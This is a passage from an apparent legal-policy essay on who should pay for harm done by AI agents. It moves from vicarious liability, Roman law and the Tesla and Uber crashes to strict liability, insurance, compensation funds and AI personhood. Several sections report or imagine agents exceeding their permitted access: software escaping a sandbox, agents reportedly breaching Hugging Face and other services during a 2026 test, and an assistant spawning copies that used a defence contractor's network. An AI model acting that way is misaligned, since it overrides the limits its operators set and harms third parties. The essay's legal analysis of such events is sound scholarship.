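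The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on liability for AI harms also took the view that AI has no legal personality in English law and cannot itself be liable, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, though a senior judge chairs the taskforce. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), it concludes that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information merely because a chatbot produced it, and that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for not using it when a competent colleague would have.

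Without vicarious liability, the clinic has a financial reason, largely unrelated to safety, to replace the nurse with the agent. Suppose nurses misread 1 urgent message in 1,000, always through carelessness. With 2,000 urgent messages a year, the clinic can expect to pay $200,000 in compensation. The agent makes half as many mistakes, so patients' expected losses fall to $100,000, but the clinic pays nothing if it has taken reasonable care itself. The clinic therefore saves $200,000 while preventing only $100,000 of harm, and its injured patients go uncompensated. Schneier makes the same complaint when he asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if software were cheaper and its mistakes were excused.

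### Ways round the missing wrongdoer

The most direct solution is to treat the agent's output as the clinic's own act, as the Munich court did with Google's overview. The clinic would then have marked the message as routine itself, and its liability would not depend on the agent having committed a tort. But a court would still have to decide what counts as careless. In *Moffatt*, Rivers asked whether the airline had taken care over its chatbot. He could have asked whether a careful employee would have given the same answer. If the clinic has tested its agent thoroughly and the agent still marks "crushing chest pain since last night" as routine, the patient wins only if the court asks the second question.

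Anat Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that the law should treat an AI system as an agent and the person or company behind it as its principal, by analogy with an employee and an employer. The principal would answer for harm the system does even if the principal had been careful. Schneier likewise wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. One objection is that legal agency depends on consent, and under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a computer program can be only an instrument of the person who uses it. However, Lior's analogy does not have to fit at every point.

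A court that uses the employment analogy should leave out one rule. An employer is generally not liable when an employee abandons the job for what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". An employer should not have to pay for an employee's private life, but an AI agent has no private life. If a clinic could call it a frolic when its agent wrote to a patient's employer, the "AI did it" defence would return for the cases in which the system had departed furthest from its instructions.

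Germany's civil code instead makes an employer pay for harm that someone unlawfully causes while doing its work, unless the employer proves that it chose and supervised that person properly. The worker need not have been at fault. If the rule were applied to software by analogy, the clinic would have to prove that it had selected its agent carefully and kept checking it, and the patient would no longer have to find out what went wrong inside the clinic. She would still lose if the clinic had done everything properly.

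Patients may do better arguing that the clinic owes them a non-delegable duty, the argument that succeeded against the diocese of Maitland-Newcastle. If the clinic has undertaken to have their messages read with care, handing the work to a good supplier does not fulfil that undertaking, and it arguably makes no difference whether the supplier is a person or a program. The British statement also covers such duties, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*.

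*Mobley v Workday* (2024) extends liability from the operator to the company that supplies its software. Derek Mobley, a Black job applicant over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and every one had turned him down. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was not his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. She thought that treating software decisions differently from human ones could gut the discrimination laws.

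The alleged agent in Mobley v. Workday was Workday itself, although people sometimes cite the case as if the algorithm were the agent. Workday is a company that can be sued and can pay, so the judge did not have to decide the legal status of an algorithm. She also relied on statutes that define an employer to include its agents, which negligence law does not do. She was deciding only whether Mobley's case could continue, not whether the software had discriminated.

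### Slaves, oxen and the peculium

Some scholars have looked to the Roman law of slavery for a model. Roman slaves were human beings whom the law classed as property, and many ran shops or managed money for their masters. A slave owned nothing, and nobody could sue him while he remained a slave. The jurists made his master answer instead, under one set of rules for the slave's delicts and another for his business dealings.

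If a slave stole something or damaged a neighbour's property, the victim sued the master. The master could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, which lawyers call noxal surrender, so he did not have to lose more than the slave was worth. Liability followed the slave, so a buyer had to answer for a delict the slave had committed before the sale, and a freed slave had to answer for his own. A master who had known about the delict and could have stopped it lost the option of surrender and had to pay in full.

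The rules for business dealings depended on the peculium, a fund that the master owned but let the slave manage. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master's liability varied with how far he had authorised the deal. Suppose a slave with a peculium of 1,000 coins agreed to buy grain for 1,500. If the slave was trading on his own initiative, the seller could recover up to 1,000 from the master. If the master had ordered the purchase, he owed the whole 1,500.

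This appeals to people who write about AI agents because the operator would know in advance the most it could lose, and anyone who dealt with the agent could ask how much money backed it. Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, finds the parallel instructive because Roman law could treat a slave as both a person and a thing, though she does not propose reviving the Roman remedies.

The model works badly as a remedy for injuries. A patient with heart damage has no use for a triage agent, and the clinic probably could not give her one, since it only licenses the software. Even if it did, the developer could supply the clinic with another copy the next morning. The peculium limited claims by people who had chosen to trade with the slave and could have asked for better security, but the patient had no say in which agent read her message. The delict rules also have the same gap as vicarious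 liability, because the master answered for a wrong that somebody had really committed. A slave could commit a delict because he was a human being who knew what he was doing.

Under Roman law, the owner of an ox that injured someone had to pay compensation or surrender the animal. Ulpian, who doubted that a town could commit fraud, also wrote that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. Roman jurists could therefore require compensation without finding the ox guilty, and this rule fits the clinic's agent better than the law of slavery does. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* observes that modern law still generally traces the harm done by objects and animals back to a person.

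There is also a moral reason to prefer the ox to the slave as a model. Noxal surrender meant giving a human being to someone he had injured, and Roman masters beat, tortured and sexually exploited their slaves. Deibel says that slavery was and is immoral, and that her comparison does not defend it. Even so, a writer who uses the slave as a convenient model of limited liability is admiring rules that worked because the law did not recognise slaves as people.

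### How the jury divided fault in Benavides v Tesla

An accident often results from more than one person's carelessness, and American juries may divide the fault by percentage. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that can steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

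The driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the design defective and the warnings inadequate, but put most of the fault on McGee.

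| | Share of fault | Share of the $129 million in compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | None | $86.4 million |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |

McGee, the driver, had already settled with the claimants and was not on trial, so his row shows only the amount implied by his share of the fault. Under Florida law each wrongdoer normally pays only its own share, so the claimants could not collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. Tesla's total was higher than McGee's, despite its smaller share of the fault, because the jury added punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

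The verdict shows that a developer can still be liable when a user is careless, particularly if the developer could have expected that kind of carelessness. It also answers the question that the clinic case left open, at least for a court that divides fault by percentages. Suppose a jury finds the clinic 60 per cent at fault for having no review and the developer 40 per cent at fault for skipping the test on misspelled messages. Of her $400,000, the patient can claim $240,000 from the clinic and $160,000 from the developer. If the clinic is bankrupt, a rule like Florida's leaves her with $160,000. In places that make each wrongdoer liable for the whole sum, she could collect all $400,000 from the developer, which would then have a worthless claim against the clinic.

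### The Tempe crash and the nearest human

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake, and investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision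 of its drivers among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Innocent IV prescribed roughly this arrangement, in which the corporate body pays and an individual is punished. But he was thinking of punishing a monastery's rulers. Vasquez, who had not designed the software, disabled the brakes or reduced the crew, was more like a monk whom the abbot had told to watch the dam.

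In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, though years of automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

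Elish selected her cases, so they show that blame can fall on the nearest human, but not how often it does. The fault percentages in *Benavides* support her argument much more than the damages do. Her argument also does not mean that the nearest human is always innocent, since Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road.

The nurse who checks the clinic's agent is in a similar position. If she reads all 2,000 urgent messages, she can expect to find one mistake a year, and few people stay alert for something so rare. She has a better chance of staying alert under the cheaper arrangement, in which the agent passes her only its doubtful readings. At the same cost per message, $12,000 pays for her to check 400 messages. These contain 70 per cent of the misreadings, so about 1 message in 570 is misread.

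Adding a nurse also solves the patient's legal problem, because the nurse is an employee who can be negligent, and the clinic is vicariously liable if she carelessly approves a misreading. The patient usually collects from the clinic, since a nurse, like a monk, probably couldn't pay for a loss of this size. The uncomfortable result is that the finding of fault is still against the nurse, and her professional regulator may read it.

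### Who bears the loss under the contract

A jury's percentages of fault determine what each company owes the patient, but the contract between the companies may shift the loss from one to the other. A liability cap limits how much the clinic can recover from the developer. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and either company may give one. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also required business customers to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from their use of the service. Some developers indemnify their customers in return, but often only against copyright claims.

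The patient did not sign the contract between the clinic and the developer, so the contract's cap on liability does not reduce her claim. If the jury holds the developer 40 per cent at fault, it still owes her $160,000. But if the clinic has promised to indemnify the developer for such claims, the developer can recover that sum from the clinic. The clinic then bears the whole $400,000, as it would if the jury had found it solely at fault.

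The English case *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987) shows how a court may treat such a clause. A company had hired out an excavator with a driver, who negligently killed a man at the customer's quarry. English law does not let a business exclude its liability for a death caused by negligence. The Court of Appeal still enforced a clause that made the customer reimburse the hire company, because the man's widow had received her compensation and the clause only settled which business bore the cost. A developer that supplies an AI agent is in much the same position as the hire company.

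Individual users can also bear losses. Schneier mentions the personal shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI are planning, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the user did not want. If the terms say that authorising the agent authorises everything it buys, the user may have to pay for the mistake.

Economists would reply that contracts can put a loss wherever the parties find it cheapest and that the price will reflect it, but this depends on clinics being able to judge how safe an agent is. Sending doubtful messages to a nurse cost the developer with 100 clinics $1.3 million a year and prevented $7 million in losses. If indemnities shift those losses to the clinics, the precaution is worth $70,000 a year to each clinic and would add only $13,000 to its bill, so well-informed clinics would gladly pay for it. A clinic that cannot tell a safer agent from a riskier one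 will probably buy the cheaper one, and the developer that left out the precaution will be indemnified against the claims.

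## Liability without fault, and insurance

Under strict liability in its fullest form, the patient would have to show only that the agent's mistake caused her loss. To see what this changes, suppose human review costs the clinic $150,000 a year instead of $60,000, and the agent cannot flag its doubtful readings, so the clinic must review every urgent message or none. The misreadings still cause an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Review now costs more than the harm it would prevent, so a clinic that skips it passes the Hand test.

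| | Fault rule | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clinic buy review? | No | No |
| Serious injuries | About one every four years | About one every four years |
| Who bears each $400,000 loss? | The patient | The clinic or the developer |
| Average yearly cost to that business | Nothing | $100,000 |

Strict liability does not make the patients any safer here, because paying $100,000 a year in compensation is cheaper than paying $150,000 for review, but it does move the loss from the patient to the clinic. The clinic saves $150,000 a year by leaving out the review, and under a fault rule the one patient harmed as a result gets no compensation. Anyone who thinks that liability should follow blame will still object to making the clinic pay, since it has done nothing wrong. Raymond of Peñafort's phrase "without fault but not without cause" fits this payment better than it fit most of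 the penalties he listed.

### Care and the amount of activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified a further difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under a fault rule, a court will consider how carefully someone drove, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. The rule gives a business a reason to take due care. Once it has, it pays for none of the accidents that still happen, so it ignores them when it decides how much of the activity to carry on.

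The agent's mistakes cost patients an average of $50 per urgent message. Suppose the clinic could attract another 1,000 urgent messages a year by advertising an overnight service, at a profit of $30 each. Without the service, the new patients would have reached a hospital nurse just as quickly, and she would almost never have misread them. The service would earn the clinic $30,000 a year and cause patients expected losses of $50,000. Under a fault rule, the clinic would open the service, and a court would examine only how carefully the clinic ran it. Under strict liability, the clinic would lose $20,000 a year on the service, so it would not open it.

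Strict liability also rewards searching for better precautions. If the clinic found a way to review messages for $80,000, it would save $20,000 a year under strict liability. Under a fault rule it would be worse off, since a court could now find it negligent for not spending the $80,000.

Shavell himself set out limits to his argument. Victims can also do more or less of something risky, and full compensation gives them less reason to hold back. And if customers know how dangerous a product is, they pay less for it, so the seller bears the cost even without liability. But patients are unlikely to know a triage agent's error rate. The case for strict liability is strongest when the victim isn't a customer, such as a company whose servers are attacked by someone else's agent.

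### Reservoirs, tigers and escaped software

The common law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. An abbot whose reservoir flooded a neighbour's field would also have been liable under this rule, whether or not anyone involved had a soul.

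Deven Desai, a professor of business law, applies this rule to AI in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). The judges in *Rylands* were concerned with things "likely to do mischief" if they escape. Desai compares these to software that escapes the sandbox, an isolated part of a computer system, where a company meant to keep it. He adds that developers have made such a claim easier to argue by describing the dangers of their own models. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 contained many pages on them.

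Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, thinks advanced AI carries some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution fully removes, which is the usual reason for calling an activity ultrahazardous. OpenAI's security test of July 2026 illustrates this risk. Porcaro recounts reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents had breached Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had breached several other services, though the only data they reportedly took were answers to the test.

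American courts rarely treat an activity as abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for it. The activity must create a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A break-in to a company's servers may cause no physical harm. AI may also not meet the second condition, since more than a billion people now use it, though Desai argues that rogue systems are not available to most of them. Judges also ask whether ordinary care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped it, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak.

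An escaped cyber agent might therefore qualify for strict liability under existing law if it physically hurt someone. The clinic's agent almost certainly would not, because sorting messages is not dangerous in the way blasting is. A legislature would have to change the law for the patient to benefit from strict liability without proving a defect.

### Whether the developer or the clinic should pay

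The legislature would also have to choose a defendant. Calabresi proposed putting the loss on whoever could avoid accidents most cheaply. For the misreadings, that is usually the developer, which sees errors across all its customers and can correct them all with one update.

The developer can also bear the loss more easily. Its 100 clinics would produce about 25 serious injuries a year. If the injuries are independent, the total cost would rarely exceed $14 million, so the developer could budget for it. The clinic would pay nothing in most years, but in roughly one year out of five it would pay at least $400,000 and might have to close.

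Shavell's argument seems to favour making the clinic liable, since the clinic decides how many messages the agent reads. But a developer that expects to pay $50 per urgent message can add $50 to its price per message, and the clinic will then account for the risk when it plans an overnight service. A flat annual licence would not have this effect. Under a uniform price, a clinic that sends the agent clear questions from a form would also pay the same rate as one that sends it garbled transcripts.

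It therefore seems best to let the patient collect from the developer, and to let the developer recover a share from the clinic if the clinic was careless. The case for holding the operator liable is stronger where the operator has altered the model or used it for a task the developer warned against. It is stronger still where the developer gave the model away and so cannot raise its price to cover claims.

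### Weil's proposal to price catastrophe

The best-known proposal for strict liability for AI comes from the American law professor Gabriel Weil. According to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), his research had mainly been on climate change, and his proposal is somewhat like a carbon tax because it makes companies pay for a danger they impose on others. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI (the most capable models) to blasting or keeping a pet tiger.

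*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his main article, faults American law for requiring proof of negligence and for greatly limiting punitive damages. The negligence requirement matters because nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system reliably do what its developer intends. A court might therefore find that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution available. In negligence cases, courts seldom consider the activity itself, which here means whether the company should have built the system at all.

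The second weakness is that some disasters are too large for any court to remedy. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible, at worst because nobody would survive to claim it. He therefore proposes that when a system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the developer should also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

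Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion, an expected loss of $10 million. The same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of first causing a smaller, $5 million accident. To make the developer face the full $10 million expected loss in advance, a court would have to award $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

That award is 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would seldom be constitutional, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. If it chose one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would be $10 billion. Experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor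 of ten.

Weil acknowledges that a company that fears punitive damages might work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents but do little to prevent a catastrophe, and everyone else would lose the warning those accidents provide. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. The Hugging Face breach probably meets this condition, because better containment would also make a worse escape less likely. The clinic's misreadings don't, because teaching an agent to read misspelled drug names does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

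Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks that fall on other people. Liability makes developers pay without anyone having to write the correct safety rules first, which is an advantage while regulators know less than the companies do. But the punitive part of Weil's proposal works only if a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe and a court rules on it in time, whereas a regulator can act without waiting for either.

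### The SAFE AI Act draft

Proposals like this began to reach Congress after the breaches of July 2026. In October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Later that month, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to the law to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

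Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, followed with a broader bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. They announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released a full draft in early December. Most of the bill concerns safety standards and government testing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

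This wording fits the case of Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI and which nobody at OpenAI meant to attack. It fits the clinic's patient less well, because she sent her message to the agent herself, and misreading a message is hard to describe as an action against her. The word "unintended" also usefully changes the old argument about machine minds, because a developer that says it never meant the system to do this has admitted one of the conditions of its own liability.

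The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors have asked for comments. It has one Republican backer. The bill would let states adopt stronger rules. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

Other members of Congress have wanted the opposite. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which offered developers protection from lawsuits if they published information about how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The protection applied when a professional, such as a doctor, had used the AI to serve a client. Such a rule would leave a clinic responsible for mistakes that only the developer could correct.

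### Objections from cost, openness and misuse

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* calls software the main source of American innovation and growth over the past two decades, and notes that developers have long been largely protected from lawsuits. The essay warns that tort liability could halt that innovation and growth.

The clinic case shows how strict liability could do harm. Suppose again that the nurses misread twice as many messages as the agent, but that none of their misreadings is careless. Patients lose $200,000 a year, and the clinic pays them nothing. The agent would halve those losses, but under strict liability the clinic or its supplier would have to pay for the remaining $100,000. So the clinic keeps its nurses, and twice as many patients suffer as would with the agent. If half of the nurses' misreadings were careless, compensation would cost the same with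 either, so the objection to strict liability depends heavily on how often courts would find people at fault.

One reply is to treat software and nurses alike by making the clinic strictly liable for misreadings by either. That would remove the distortion, but it would rewrite medical liability to fix a problem with software. Another is to subsidise useful systems from taxes if their makers cannot charge for all the good the systems do. Denying compensation to the injured also subsidises these systems, but at the expense of the patients who were misread.

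Small companies complain that a large developer can spread its losses over many customers, while a start-up serving three clinics could fail after one $400,000 award. The burden is heavier still for makers of open models, who may earn nothing from them. Hong Wu, who prefers fault-based liability, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, but concedes that openness may increase misuse.

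In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute, Tsalidis (2026) proposes limiting strict liability to catastrophic harm and to those who develop and release the most powerful systems. This would spare start-ups but would not help a clinic patient who suffers an ordinary injury. For ordinary injuries, it is better to exempt whoever gives a model away and hold the business that sells a service built on it strictly liable. The exemption is hardest to defend for a very dangerous open model, because nobody can withdraw it after the first accident.

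When a user misuses a model, it can be unclear whose activity caused the harm. If a user tells a model to help him break into a bank, a strictly liable developer might have to pay for the robbery, although no one would hold a carmaker liable because the robber escaped in its car. The SAFE AI Act draft partly avoids this problem by covering only unintended actions. But intended and unintended actions are harder to separate when a user asks for a security test and the agent also attacks a stranger's server. A court could divide the loss between the user and the developer, as the jury did in *Benavides*. It would then have to decide who pays the share of a user with no money. If the developer always had to pay it, the developer would be insuring every criminal among its customers.

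### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Shavell himself raised one of the strongest objections in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that each year, even on a precaution that would remove the danger.

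Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find and test for risks before release. For the largest risks, that incentive almost disappears because a company cannot pay more than its assets, and switching from negligence to strict liability does not restore it. Weil's early punitive damages are one response, but they are subject to the same limit. A company set up with very little money, or an AI system made liable in its own name, would have the same problem with smaller harms.

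Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's proposal to combine strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The developer would then pay for the risk through its annual premium, whether or not anything goes wrong. If testing on misspelled messages prevents 30 per cent of the clinic's misreadings, it lowers expected claims by $30,000 a year, and an insurer that checks the tests can reduce the premium by about that much.

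The law can also place liability directly on the insurer. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A similar rule for medical software would let the patient collect her $400,000 while lawyers for the two companies argued about the model.

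### What insurers will cover

All this assumes that someone will sell the insurance. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American market, made new standard clauses available. Insurers can use them to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

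An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused thousands of losses at once. The developer can rely on its average of 25 injuries a year only if the injuries are independent of one another, but a bad update can reach all 100 clinics on the same night.

Some insurers have moved in the other direction. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Armilla tests a model first and pays if its performance later falls far enough below the original level. This suits the clinic's problem quite well, but the policy would not pay for an agent that misread 1 message in 2,000 when tested and still does, because its performance has not fallen.

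Insurance cover for even the largest AI companies looks small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

Insurance exclusions weaken strict liability where it was supposed to help most. A clinic may discover only after an accident that its policy no longer covers the agent, leaving the patient with a valid claim against a business that cannot pay. If the law requires insurance that nobody will sell, it effectively bans the system. That may be right for a system whose risks no insurer will cover at any price. But insurers also refuse coverage when they merely lack data, and a ban for that reason could keep out safe products.

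### Compensation funds and the nuclear model

With a compensation fund, an injured person doesn't have to find a defendant who can pay. The United States compensates people for certain vaccine injuries from a fund supported by a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. For oil spills from tankers, an international scheme makes the shipowner strictly liable up to a limit and requires insurance. A fund financed by companies that receive oil covers losses beyond that, up to a further limit. A levy on AI services could pay the clinic's patient in the same way. However, a flat levy would be a weak deterrent, because a developer that tests thoroughly would pay the same as one that doesn't.

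Nuclear liability law combines all these devices. Under the main international conventions, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to victims, whether or not it was at fault, even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident. The operator must carry insurance, and national law may cap what it owes. In the United States, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

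Cristian Trout proposes something similar in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for the most serious AI accidents, and would have to carry insurance. The American nuclear scheme is attractive because all plant owners help pay for an accident at any one plant, so each has a reason to watch the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

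The comparison with nuclear power is weaker on numbers and control. The United States has more than 90 licensed reactors, all at fixed sites. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so the pool would be small, and once a developer publishes a model, nobody can inspect every copy. Exclusive liability would also protect the clinic from any claim, even if it had ignored repeated warnings.

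The cap is the most doubtful part. It makes insurance possible, but it also relieves the developer of the losses that Weil most wanted it to pay for. Removing the cap, however, does not ensure that the developer can pay. Japan had set no limit on nuclear operators' liability when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011. The operator had ¥120 billion of cover for the site, but victims' compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, and the company has been able to pay only with state financing.

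## Making the AI system itself liable

Under every rule considered so far, the injured patient claims against a company, its insurer or a fund. A legislature could instead make the clinic's agent a legal person and let her sue it. The agent would not have to be human to qualify. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the American lawyer Christopher Stone's remark that the lawyer's world "is peopled with inanimate right-holders" such as trusts, ships and corporations.

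The obstacles are practical. The patient would have to show which agent misread her message, and that agent would have to still exist when the court gave judgment and have money to pay her. Somebody would have to accept the court papers and speak for it, since, like Coke's corporation, it could not attend in person. If the aim is also to protect future patients, losing the case would have to change what the agent does.

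### Which agent misread the message

The best candidate for defendant is probably the clinic's own installation, with its instructions and records. The developer runs one model for all 100 clinics, so if the model were the defendant, one patient's judgment would fall on something that 99 other clinics also depend on. If the system starts a new copy of the model for each message and closes it after sorting the message, the copy that made the mistake ceased to exist seconds later. The developer may replace the installation's model overnight, but the law could still treat the installation as the same agent, as Alfenus treated a ship as the same ship after its planks had changed.

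The responsible AI system is harder to identify in larger tasks. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent named in the logs.

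Arbel and colleagues say that the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each thing an AI system does to a human being or company that may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. The clinic's patient needs only thin identity, which she already has because she knows which clinic she wrote to. Thick identity matters only if the law is to act on the agent directly.

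### The European Parliament's electronic person

The best-known official proposal is in a February 2017 resolution on robotics. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was the last in a list of options that also included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. Parliament did not explain in the resolution where an electronic person would get the money to pay for damage.

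In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also considered which legal model an electronic person might follow. If it were modelled on a natural person, it would acquire human rights, such as dignity or a right to be paid. A company has people who represent and direct it, and a trust has a trustee, so neither model fits a robot that acts alone.

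The letter's technical argument is out of date, since AI agents now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Its legal argument describes how companies and trusts work now, and a legislature could in principle design a new kind of legal person that works differently. The legislature would still have to specify who represents that person and what assets it pays with.

The Parliament itself changed its mind, and in October 2020 it adopted a resolution on liability stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) counts the 2025 withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive as part of the same retreat. That seems wrong, because the directive had never involved personhood for AI. Baeyaert more convincingly observes that the European Union, the United States and China all prefer to regulate the people and organisations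 that build and use AI systems.

### Suing an agent as if it were a ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) starts with a harder case than the clinic's. An agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms somebody, and no responsible person can be found.

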